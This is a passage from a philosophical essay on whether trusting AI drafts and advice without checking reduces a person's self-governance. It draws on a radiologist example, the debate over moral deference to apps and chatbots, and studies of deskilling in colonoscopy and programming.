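If a disposition not to check lessens self-governance by its nature, as the conceptual account holds, then people govern themselves less whenever they trust their memories, and hardly anyone governs themselves in anything. Defenders of the account could make an exception for memory, but they would then have to explain how software is different.

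Nguyen's account also fits the planner closely, because on it a person can decide to trust something on good evidence, and can question it in general while trusting it in each particular case. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how often people misremember and accepts that her own memory is fallible, but never doubts her memory of what she had for breakfast. The planner likewise questions the software every quarter, but not the draft in front of him.

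Nguyen also points out that companies can alter the software people rely on, which they cannot do to a person's memories. Google stores the couple's shopping list, so it could change what they buy by adding or deleting items. A search engine directs its users' attention, and its owners can alter how it works without the users knowing. Nguyen says that people who trust such tools "outsource" part of their agency and leave it open to hidden tinkering.

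This gives defenders of the conceptual account a better reply. Pettit's example of the kind master was hard to apply to Ben, because checking seemed to protect only his patients. But if the software has become part of how Ben acts, whoever controls it can change what he does, and he is exposed to this even if the supplier never exploits it. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a related dilemma. People who refuse help from AI may become unable to act effectively in a complicated world, while people who accept it may get their priorities from whoever frames their choices.

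But the reply works only for tools that someone else can change. Nobody can secretly reprogram a climbing rope, yet a climber who never inspects hers is as complacent as Ben. The danger of capture is therefore a reason to be careful about which tools to trust, but it does not show that trusting without checking in itself lessens self-governance. Nguyen draws a similar conclusion, criticizing the overly eager adoption of new technology but not unquestioning trust in general.

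### Habits and skills

Much of what skilled people do is also unmonitored. An experienced driver changes gear while talking and may not remember doing it. Di Nucci has argued that such automatic actions are genuine actions, even if the driver didn't think about changing gear beforehand. The philosopher Peter Railton, who writes about "fluent agency", points out that deliberation itself depends on such skills. Deliberating is something people do, so if they had to deliberate before doing anything, they could never begin.

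Raz argues that automatic processes often help us conform to our reasons better than our rational capacities do. Thinking can even get in the way, as it would if someone who touched a hot pan stopped to consider whether to let go. If people can act well, and for reasons, without monitoring what they do, then a lack of monitoring cannot by itself defeat agency.

But a skilled habit breaks off when something feels wrong. If the gears grind, the driver starts paying attention at once. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, including the capacity to notice when an outcome does not match one's expectations and to revise those expectations. They also observe that "wired-in" behavior takes little thought and works well in familiar circumstances, but makes an agent less flexible when circumstances change.

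Ben's signing is a habit too, and something like a jammed button would probably interrupt it. But signing a draft that misses a fracture feels the same as signing a correct one, so the errors that matter do not interrupt his habit. As Buijsman and colleagues noted, AI systems rarely give warning when they fail.

Ordinary habits can also go wrong without the person noticing. A man who sets out for the beach on a Saturday may drive to work out of habit and realize it only in the parking lot. He made every turn skillfully, but most people would say he had lost control of where he was going. This supports the conceptual account, because it suggests that a person controls a habit only to the extent that he would notice it going wrong.

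The argument from habit refutes the view that self-governance requires constant attention, but Frankfurt's idea of guidance never required that, since his coasting driver only has to be ready to intervene. To govern himself this way, a person needs something that would prompt him to intervene when necessary. The sound of the gears does this for a driver. Software could do it by flagging low-confidence drafts, if the flags were reliable and Ben paid attention to them. Otherwise he has to schedule his own checks, as the planner does when he compares drafts with images each quarter.

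### Devices as parts of a person

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend beyond the body. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record anything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. They argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. For this to be true, he must have the notebook with him reliably, be able to consult it easily, and automatically accept what it contains.

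Ben's critics object that he automatically accepts what his software produces. On this view, that acceptance means the software might be part of his mind, while Ana's software is not part of hers because she questions its output. If so, Ben did read the images, using a part of himself that a supplier built.

There are several problems with this. Otto wrote the entries himself, and Clark and Chalmers considered requiring the person to have consciously endorsed the information in the past, though they weren't sure this was necessary. Ben has never endorsed what the drafts contain. Nguyen also mentions a worry that theories of this type lead to "bloat", in which people count as knowing far too much. On such a theory, Ben would count as knowing what was in 1,000 images he had never opened.

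Even if the software were part of Ben, it wouldn't follow that he governs it. A phobia is part of the person who has it, but it can stop him from doing what he thinks best. And if someone secretly changed the address in Otto's notebook, Otto would set off for the wrong street without any doubts. This interference is more serious the more the notebook is part of his mind. The extended-mind argument therefore makes the problem of capture worse, because a supplier that altered Ben's software would be altering how Ben himself thinks.

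Nguyen's argument requires only that people can integrate tools into how they think and act. This is much less controversial than Clark and Chalmers's claim that a notebook can be part of a mind, and the argument does not depend on that claim.

### Choosing a policy and drifting into one

The planner fares better than the drifter in each of these arguments. The planner chose to stop checking, but that choice alone does not explain the difference.

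Wolff compares two ways of consenting to other people's decisions. In one, the members of a community unanimously agree on principles for settling economic disputes, and an arbitration board applies them. A member who loses a case must accept the ruling but remains autonomous, because the principles came from his own will. In the other, a citizen promises to obey whatever a parliament enacts, although its members have no obligation to vote as he would. Wolff says this citizen has become the willing subject of other people, even if he likes the laws they pass.

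The planner is somewhere between the two. He set the terms for relying on the software, including which scans it may handle and what would make him stop. But he did not choose the principles it uses to read an image, and he may not know them. If he had also promised himself never to reconsider, he would be much closer to Wolff's obedient citizen.

The drifter is more like an employee in one of Koralus's examples. The company enrolls its staff in a retirement plan unless they opt out, and some stay in it because they never look at the form. They were free to choose but never considered the choice. They may be glad of the pension later, just as the drifter may approve of his habit when asked about it.

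How a habit began matters less than whether the person would change it. Suppose the drifter heard that his colleagues had found a run of missed fractures and immediately started checking again. He would have more control over his reports than someone who made a careful decision ten years ago and now refuses to discuss it. Many useful habits begin without a decision, and a person can take control of one later by working out when he should stop.

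Still, a decision based on evidence makes it easier to notice when things have changed. Suppose the planner's records led him to expect about two errors in 1,000 drafts. If he then finds five in a sample of 100, he knows something is wrong. The drifter has no expected error rate to compare with that result, and can tell himself that every system makes mistakes. In Chai and Railton's terms, he can't learn from a mismatch between expectation and outcome, because he had no definite expectation.

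The planner can govern himself in deciding not to check and still not be entitled to make that decision. If the hospital employs him to read every image, he is breaking an agreement, however carefully he thought about it.

### Whether occasional review is enough

A defender of the conceptual account can reply that the planner governs only his general arrangement with the software. When he signs a particular patient's report, he is as unprepared to correct it as the drifter is.

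That is true, but it is also true of Ana most of the time. If she compares one draft in ten with its image, she signs the other 900 each year without knowing whether they are right. If self-governance requires being ready to correct each report, Ana lacks it for nine reports out of ten. If her sampling is enough, the planner's reviews seem to be enough too, since he also checks a sample and would change what he does if he found too many errors. The main difference is that she spreads her checks over the year and he does his in batches.

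To calculate the effect of this difference, suppose that the faulty update from Ana's earlier example, which put errors into 5 percent of drafts, arrives at a random time, and that a careful look still catches 60 percent of those errors. Ana and the planner each sign 1,000 reports a year and check an average of 100 drafts. At each review, the planner has the current version of the software draft new reports on a set of recent images. He compares these drafts with the images within a few days and goes back to checking everything if he finds an error.

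| How the checks are spread | Average number of reports signed before the fault comes to light | Faulty reports among them | Chance of finding a fault that lasts only one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft in ten, all year | 330 | 16 | 22% |
| 25 drafts every quarter | 340 | 17 | 18% |
| 100 drafts every year | 550 | 28 | 8% |
| 500 drafts every five years | 2,500 | 125 | under 2% |

With quarterly reviews, the planner has almost as much control as Ana, so anyone who thinks Ana governs her work should say nearly the same of the planner. The table omits the drifter because he would never find the fault himself.

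Review loses value gradually as it becomes less frequent, and how fast it does so depends on how quickly the software can change. A review every five years might be enough for a pocket calculator. If a supplier updates its software every month, a yearly review tests only one version in twelve. Ben would do better to review the software after each update, or whenever the hospital starts to see a different kind of patient, than to wait for a fixed date.

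Frequent reviews can also be worthless. If the planner would keep signing whatever he found, a weekly review would give him no more control than the drifter has. The same is true if he reads the supplier's summary of its own performance instead of opening the images. Someone who has stopped checking drafts because they are always right can easily stop checking his policy for the same reason, and he may keep scheduling the review long after he has started signing it unread.

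## Is anything lost if the machine is never wrong?

The planner reviews his software because it might start to fail. Every argument about Ben so far has left that possibility open, and even his error-free year could have been luck. Suppose instead that the software cannot be wrong about an X-ray and will always be available, and that Ben knows this. If something is still wrong with signing drafts unread, the reason can't be that he might miss a tumour.

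The three accounts imply similar things about most real hospitals, but they differ on this one. On the risk-based account, Ben loses nothing. Under the checking rule, no check is worth making when the chance of error is zero, so Ana wastes 5 units of effort each time she opens an image. On the conceptual account, Ben has lost as much self-governance as he did with ordinary software, because his disposition not to check is the same. On the erosion account, he has lost something only if ten years of signing have left him unable to read an X-ray. In that case he has lost an ability he needs to govern his own work, even though no patient will suffer for it.

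The argument from guidance gives an odd result in this hospital. Ana is still ready to overrule a wrong draft, just as a wine glass in a padded safe is still fragile. But no draft will ever be wrong, so her only remaining control over the reports' accuracy is the ability to reduce it by overruling a correct draft. A defender of the conceptual account can insist that she still has something Ben lacks, but it is hard to see why she should want it.

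Pocket calculators raise the same difficulty. Most people trust them completely, and nobody thinks a shopkeeper who does so has lost control of his accounts, as he would have if a disposition not to check always lessened self-governance. Defenders of the conceptual account therefore need to say which matters a person must judge for himself, however good the machine is. Morality is the most promising candidate, and philosophers have long argued about whether people should take their moral views from someone else.

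### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) says that he depends on his phone's map app to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions. A user might ask it whether the pleasure of eating a steak outweighs the animal's suffering, and believe the answer. Many people feel something is wrong with this, or at least less than ideal. Howell thinks the feeling would remain even if we knew the app was reliable.

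Howell defines deference as forming and keeping a belief because someone else holds it. If a man asks a friend for advice, sees the point of it and adopts her reasons, he has not deferred, because his belief no longer depends on hers. Howell finds some kinds of deference more troubling than others. Relying on a scientist about whether an animal can suffer seems harmless, even if a moral conclusion follows. Asking a priest to weigh values one already holds, such as honesty and respect for one's parents, is somewhat troubling. Taking one's basic values from someone else is the most troubling.

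Howell thinks people should usually defer when asking is the only easy way to learn the right answer, because otherwise they may do something seriously wrong. In the same way, a person with no Phillips screwdriver is right to use a flathead, although a Phillips would have been better. Howell thinks the shortcoming is in the person, not in the act of deferring.

One of Howell's characters, Gary, wants to do the right thing but distrusts his own moral intuitions, so he looks up every moral question in an app and follows the answer. Gary has one important virtue, in that he cares about getting moral questions right and is good at finding the answers. But if he gives money to the poor because the app recommends it, the gift doesn't come from generosity. A generous person is reliably inclined to give, feels good about giving, and has beliefs that fit these feelings, whereas Gary might resent every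 dollar. Howell contrasts people like Gary with Ursula, who cannot explain her moral views and leaves the theory to others, but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

Part of this diagnosis is conceptual. A belief that Gary holds only on the app's word cannot be fully integrated with his feelings and other convictions. If it were, those feelings and convictions would support it, and he would no longer be deferring. Howell also makes causal claims, such as that deference can impede the development of virtue. Covaci (2019) takes up a similar worry, arguing that repeated deference hinders the exercise and growth of people's practical deliberation. That argument is closer to the erosion account.

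None of these complaints depends on errors, so they would apply even to a perfect app. But Howell rejects the idea that Gary's problem is a lack of autonomy. Gary freely chooses to consult the app, and once he knows what is right, he is free to do it or not. He depends on the app, but everyone's actions depend on many things outside them, and if such dependence ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. A person can also be self-governing without being virtuous, since a thoughtful miser may direct his whole life by his own values.

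Howell further supports the conceptual account by observing that we expect people to justify their moral views with their own reasons, and that they fail us if they can only point to an authority. This resembles Westlund's condition that autonomous people hold themselves answerable for their commitments. Suppose Gary is right to refuse to visit his dying father, but when his sister asks why, he can tell her only that the app advised against it. He could defend his policy of using the app, as Ben could defend relying on software, but she wants to know what Gary has against their father. Since he has no answer, it is natural to say that the decision was not fully his.

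### Understanding why an action is right

Hills (2013) holds in *Moral Testimony* that people like Gary lack moral understanding. Understanding why an action is wrong includes being able to follow an explanation, explain it in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. An app could tell Gary that eating meat is wrong, but he would have to develop these abilities through practice, as people do when they learn to swim.

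Hills gives two main reasons to want moral understanding. The first is that it helps people judge correctly in new situations. This is a risk-based reason, and it no longer applies if a perfect app is always available. The second is that understanding contributes to virtue and moral worth. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make the action right, so in her view it has no moral worth either. This second reason is conceptual, because it applies however reliable his source is.

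Howell disputes this. A girl who learns from her priest that lying is wrong may later tell the truth because lying is wrong. The priest's word explains how she knows this, but it need not be her reason for acting. The philosopher Julia Markovits similarly argues that a patient who takes a medicine on good medical advice can do the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that Markovits has trouble distinguishing the patient from the doctor, who responds to the evidence about the medicine itself.

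The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, accepts that testimony gives people at most knowledge, not understanding, but doubts that ignoring a reliable answer would help them understand more. A student who looks up a solution at the back of the textbook can still work out the proof. If so, Gary loses understanding only by never asking why the app is right, not by believing it. His fault would then be much like a complacent disposition, and he could correct it without doubting any answer. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that designers who want artificial moral advisers to improve people should build them to inspire moral action rather than to serve as authorities.

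It is still unclear whether someone who lacks moral understanding governs himself less. Hills describes an ideal of virtue, and she accepts that some people should do as they are told. A temperate person might stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop should not try to do the same. If he knows this and asks a friend to decide for him, he still lacks temperance, but he seems to be governing himself rather well.

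### The duty to avoid doing wrong

The philosopher David Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference. In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, he nevertheless argues that it is sometimes a duty:

1. Other things being equal, people must minimize the risk that they will act wrongly.
2. A person can sometimes reduce this risk by deferring to someone whose moral judgement is better than his own.
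3. Therefore, other things being equal, he must sometimes defer.

Suppose that Gary faces 50 difficult moral choices a year, and that he would get about five wrong on his own but none if he followed a perfect app. If he insisted on using his own judgement, his mistakes would harm other people for the sake of his moral education. Enoch's argument is based on risk, and it goes further than the checking rule. Under that rule, Ben could stop checking when the software was good enough, but if Enoch is right, Gary must follow the app.

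The philosopher Karen Jones describes a less fanciful case. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognizing it unless it is obvious. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why. If he had relied on his own judgement, he would have been more independent but less faithful to his commitment.

The condition "other things being equal" leaves room for the objection that Gary's understanding might be worth some risk to others. That is plausible if his mistakes would be minor, but much less so if they would seriously harm people.

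Enoch explains why deference seems fishy by appealing to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement, which are directed at the particular things that make an action good or bad. A decent person who refuses to mock a friend cares about her humiliation, not merely about avoiding whatever is wrong. If he learned from an app that mocking her is wrong, he might still be unmoved by her feelings. According to Enoch, people are uneasy about any evidence that an action is wrong if it doesn't show why. His explanation doesn't depend on errors, so he can hold that Gary must use a perfect app and that something is missing when Gary does. But what is missing is again an emotional response, not control over his own life.

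### Being true to oneself

*Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity* (Mogensen, 2015) offers the explanation closest to self-governance. It attributes the unease about moral deference to the ideal of being true to oneself. One way to develop this idea draws on evidence that people see moral character as the core of who someone is. Someone who takes moral views from an app would then act less from their own character, even if every view was correct. This explanation is conceptual, and Mogensen himself doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives philosophical scrutiny. If he is right, the unease is real but gives people little reason not to defer.

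Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested whether people see deference this way. In the first experiment, 451 people in the United States read about Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realizes that eating it raises moral issues. A reliable friend tells her it is wrong. In one version, Eleanor thinks the matter through and agrees, and in the other she simply believes her friend. She becomes a vegetarian in both. On a five-point scale, people's feelings about her averaged 3.60 if she had thought it through and 2.86 if she had deferred. Their agreement that she was being true to herself was also lower when she deferred, at 2.50 compared with 3.82.

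The second experiment, with about 900 people, added a version in which Eleanor asks how to cook meat and her friend recommends a searing pan. This time the scale ran from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Thought it through | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about Eleanor, eating meat | 4.81 | 4.11 |
| Feelings about Eleanor, cooking meat | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| True to herself, eating meat | 5.09 | 3.59 |
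| True to herself, cooking meat | 5.60 | 4.85 |

People thought deferring made Eleanor somewhat less true to herself even when the question was about cooking, but they disapproved only in the moral case. In both experiments, authenticity ratings statistically accounted for over 70 percent of the drop in feelings when she deferred about the morality of eating meat.

This supports Mogensen's explanation of the unease, but it doesn't show that Eleanor governs herself less. The participants gave both ratings in one sitting, so some may have disliked her first and called her inauthentic as a result. Those who agreed with her about meat were also more likely to say that she was true to herself, although Brick adjusted for this. Brick adds that participants may have suspected her of posing, by adopting a view to please her friend. But Eleanor could defer without posing, and then the suspicion would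 be unfair.

### Moral advice from chatbots

Nobody has built Google Morals, but people already ask chatbots for moral advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) studies how such advice changes people's minds about everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, and whether people follow an AI model because they trust it or because they find its reasons convincing.

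In their first experiment, everyone read advice that an AI model had written, but the researchers told some people that it came from a human philosopher. People rated the human adviser as more trustworthy, yet the advice persuaded them equally under either label. In the second, participants first interacted with a real model that the researchers had altered to give either sensible or inappropriate answers. The quality of those answers made no difference to how far the model's later advice persuaded them. In the third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendations. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

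*Justification optional* describes a similar result from an experiment with 1,269 people. They accepted a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma no more readily with an argument than without one. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so the pattern is not limited to machines.

Landes and colleagues conclude that users judge each answer by whether it seems good enough, which the researchers consider a poor way to approach moral advice. If they are right, many people defer on the same matters where Brick's participants disapproved of deferring. Still, a recommendation given without reasons can prompt someone to think. A person who hears "offer your partner the last slice" may see the reason at once and change his mind through his own judgement. So the finding that good reasons had no effect is evidence of deference, but not proof. The altered chatbot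 raises a different worry, because people who ignore an adviser's past mistakes are taking a risk whether or not they also lose agency. Measuring persuasion can't settle whether they would lose something by following a perfect adviser, because that depends on what self-governance involves.

### Doubts that creep back in

The Google Morals case depends on readers accepting that the app is reliable. If they secretly doubt it, their unease may only be a reaction to risk. There is some evidence for this. Brick reports that James Andow found people less willing to call a moral belief knowledge if it came from someone else than if it came from first-hand experience, but they made no such distinction for beliefs about ordinary facts. Andow also found signs that people thought it less legitimate to trust others about morality because they expected more disagreement and deception about moral questions.

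Some philosophers explain the unease in a similar way. Paulina Sliwa argues that many of the standard examples involve controversial questions, such as eating meat, on which reliable sources are hard to find. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* compares moral deference with deferring to someone no better placed to know the answer. If these explanations are complete, nothing would be wrong with using an app that really was better than its users.

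Howell tries to exclude such doubts with a case that involves nobody else. A man with "moral amnesia" has forgotten his values but discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd for him to adopt that belief merely because he once held it, although he would happily trust his former self about his wife's name. He has no reason to suspect his former self of manipulating him, but the case doesn't exclude doubts about error, because his former self is much more likely to have been wrong about abortion than about his wife's name.

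Nobody could know that a moral app was infallible. To check its record, a user would already have to know the right answers, and would then hardly need the app. Howell replies that the user could test it on questions he can answer and then trust it on others. He adds that most people rightly trust theoretical physicists, even though they can't check their record either. This shows that a user could have good grounds for relying on the app, but he would still be extrapolating from easy questions to hard ones. By contrast, anyone who doubts a calculator can work out the sum on paper. Readers may therefore find it much easier to believe in a perfect calculator than in a perfect moral adviser, and this alone could explain part of the contrast between them.

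According to Lewis (2020), philosophers who object to moral deference, who call themselves pessimists about it, hold that their objection applies even when a person knows the source to be reliable. To test whether other people share that view, researchers could describe advisers who are right 80, 95, 99 and 100 percent of the time and ask people how they feel about someone who defers to each. If people's unease came only from the risk of error, it should shrink towards zero as the adviser improved, but if part of it had another source, it should level off above zero. Brick's experiments can't settle this, because Eleanor's friend was only "normally" reliable.

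Even a clear result would only show what people think. If they still objected to a perfect adviser, they might be objecting to a lack of virtue, understanding or feeling rather than a loss of agency, so the experimenters would also have to ask whether the person who defers is in charge of his decision.

### Which matters a person has to judge for himself

Howell describes some troubling cases outside morality. A surgeon who brings a medical textbook to an operation will worry his patient, and Howell wouldn't think him much of a surgeon even if he used the book flawlessly. A doctor who must constantly enter lists of symptoms into a computer may be good at looking things up, but that isn't the skill we ask of doctors.

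Ben is much like that doctor. Yet we want doctors to have medical skill mainly because it helps them heal us. If the book were perfect and anyone could use it, a patient would have little reason to prefer the surgeon to anyone else with steady hands. Howell also says that if such professionals doubted their competence and quit, we would have no further complaint. They fall short as surgeons and doctors, but it doesn't follow that they have lost control of their lives.

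Deferring to others about taste is closer to deferring about morality. Howell sees nothing wrong with wearing whichever shirt his wife recommends, but thinks it would be strange to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he couldn't see that himself. Enoch likewise says that the unease about moral deference extends to other questions about what is good or right.

These cases suggest a limit to the conceptual account. A shopkeeper who uses a calculator to work out how much money he has still decides what to do with it. A map application finds the way to a destination its user chose. But Gary would rely on Google Morals to determine what to care about. If self-governance means directing one's actions by one's own judgements and values, a person can leave facts and methods to a machine and still govern himself, as long as he uses them for ends he has considered. This would explain why Howell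 finds it less troubling to ask a priest to apply values one already has than to take one's basic values from him.

The limit makes the conceptual account more plausible, but it also excludes most of what operators do with automation, which concerns matters of fact such as whether an altimeter is right or a bone is broken. If the software were perfect, Ben would lose no self-governance by accepting its findings without reading them.

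Some drafts go beyond findings, however. Suppose one describes a lung nodule with an 11 percent chance of cancer, as in Carl's case, and ends with "no follow-up needed". That recommendation depends on how bad missing a cancer would be, compared with the cost, radiation and worry of another scan. If Ben signs the draft unread, he endorses a judgement about what matters that he has never considered. Software could be infallible about this only if there were a correct way to weigh these things. If the correct way depends on what the patient cares about, the judgement has to come from the patient, and Ben could not supply it by looking harder at the image.

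## Does reliance wear down the abilities that self-governance needs?

On the erosion account, signing drafts unread for ten years could harm Ben by weakening abilities he needs to govern himself, such as reading an X-ray. Ten years without a missed tumour would not disprove this, because the harm is to his agency. Researchers can still test whether relying on the drafts weakens his abilities, because that is a causal claim. If Ben practiced on old images every weekend and stayed as good as ever, he would avoid the harm, even though he would be just as complacent on weekdays.

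Careful people can lose their skills too. Ana checks her drafts, but she always has the software's answer in front of her, so she may slowly lose the ability to reach a diagnosis without it.

### How reliance could feed itself

The account describes a loop in which a machine takes over a task, the person practices it less, and his skill declines. His confidence may decline too. His judgement is then worse compared with the machine's, which gives him a better reason to rely on the machine.

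Ben's earlier figures show how strong the loop could be. The software got 20 images in 1,000 wrong and Ben alone got 60 wrong, so when they disagreed, he was right about one time in four. If lack of practice raised his errors to 200 in 1,000, he would be right only about one time in thirteen. Deferring was sensible at the start and would now be even more sensible, partly because his earlier deferring had weakened his skill.

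Older evidence suggests that people learn less when they do less of the work. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* describes the "generation effect", a finding from the 1970s that people remember material better if they work harder to memorize it. In a later experiment, people used software to solve a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Those who were shown which moves were allowed solved it faster at first, but those without the prompts did better in the long run and remembered more about how to solve it eight months later.

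Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two further ways the loop could work. When AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder than it used to. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do, and may give up on problems they could have solved.

The loop is a problem even for Ben the planner, because his quarterly reviews depend on his ability to read images. Suppose a faulty update again puts errors into 5 percent of drafts. If he can spot 60 percent of them, a review of 25 drafts has a 53 percent chance of exposing the fault. If he has become so rusty that he spots only 20 percent, the chance falls to 22 percent. He would probably take clean reviews as evidence that the software was fine.

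### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. The AI ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

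The AI may not have caused all of this fall. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The rate also fell furthest in the clinics where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before the AI arrived. Either they had become less careful even with its help, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

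Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised another doubt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The doctors had over 27 years of experience on average, and Osmani asked whether they could lose a skill in three months or had only changed their habits. If they had become complacent, waiting for the AI to mark growths even when it was off, they might do as well as before once someone reminded them to look. Only evidence that they looked carefully and no longer recognized growths would directly support the erosion account, because it would show that they had lost an ability.

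A newer trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimeters.

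| Examinations with a growth found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may have been temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI on other days. If so, the result looks more like a sign of habit than of lost ability.

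But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true fall from 28 to about 23 percent. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one, and about 3,400 to detect a drop half that size. The experienced Norwegian doctors had just over 1,000 in each period. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss.

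Other findings also point away from deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and co-workers in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors' growing experience complicates that result too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it had past records from only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the research on clinicians does not establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance is.

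### Learning with the answers at hand

Someone who relies on a machine from the beginning may never acquire the skill. The evidence for this is stronger because several researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, a set of ready-made code. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program hosted the research, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing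 questions for the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent on the quiz. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 percent, and four others who kept asking it to fix or verify their code averaged 24 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been better programmers or more interested in the library. Still, the people who kept asking for fixes and checks learned very little despite being active throughout, so activity alone is evidently not enough for learning.

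Liu and colleagues tested whether AI affects both people's performance and their willingness to keep trying. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant for most of the problems, then lost it without warning before the last three. Everyone could skip a problem without penalty.

| Last three problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
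|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is more reliable than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants who had AI could pass by copying its answers. When the researchers instead excluded people based on a test taken without AI, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

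Each session lasted about fifteen minutes, too short a time to forget fractions, and the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed. The participants may have had less practice at the harder problems, or they may have been annoyed at losing the assistant when nothing depended on their answers. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

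Longer studies suggest that the design of the tool matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to support learning partly avoided this harm.

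Comparisons between people who choose to use AI and people who don't are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But the people who asked may have been weaker to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. The elite programmers may have used AI to practice more effectively, and the others may have used it to avoid practicing.

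People can also fail to take in work they hand in as their own. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. Immediately afterwards, 48 percent of those who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85 percent of those who had worked without it. A student who can't remember any of her program will have trouble answering for it, even if she is still able to learn programming.

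### From a lost skill to lost self-governance

These studies measure growths found, quiz scores and fractions solved, not self-governance. Most people with calculators have become worse at long division, yet they run their lives as well as their grandparents did. Defenders of the erosion account therefore need an argument that connects losing a skill to losing agency.

Carr argues that automation causes mental faculties to degenerate. Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at the tasks they hand over, but he doesn't think this is always bad. He gives the example of budgeting, which bores him and which he has repeatedly failed at. His bank now sorts his spending automatically, and he saves more money than before even though he no longer tries to track his spending in his head. Danaher says that to make degeneration a general objection to AI assistants, Carr would have to show either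 that it spreads beyond the task or that it destroys an ability so valuable that life would be much worse without it.

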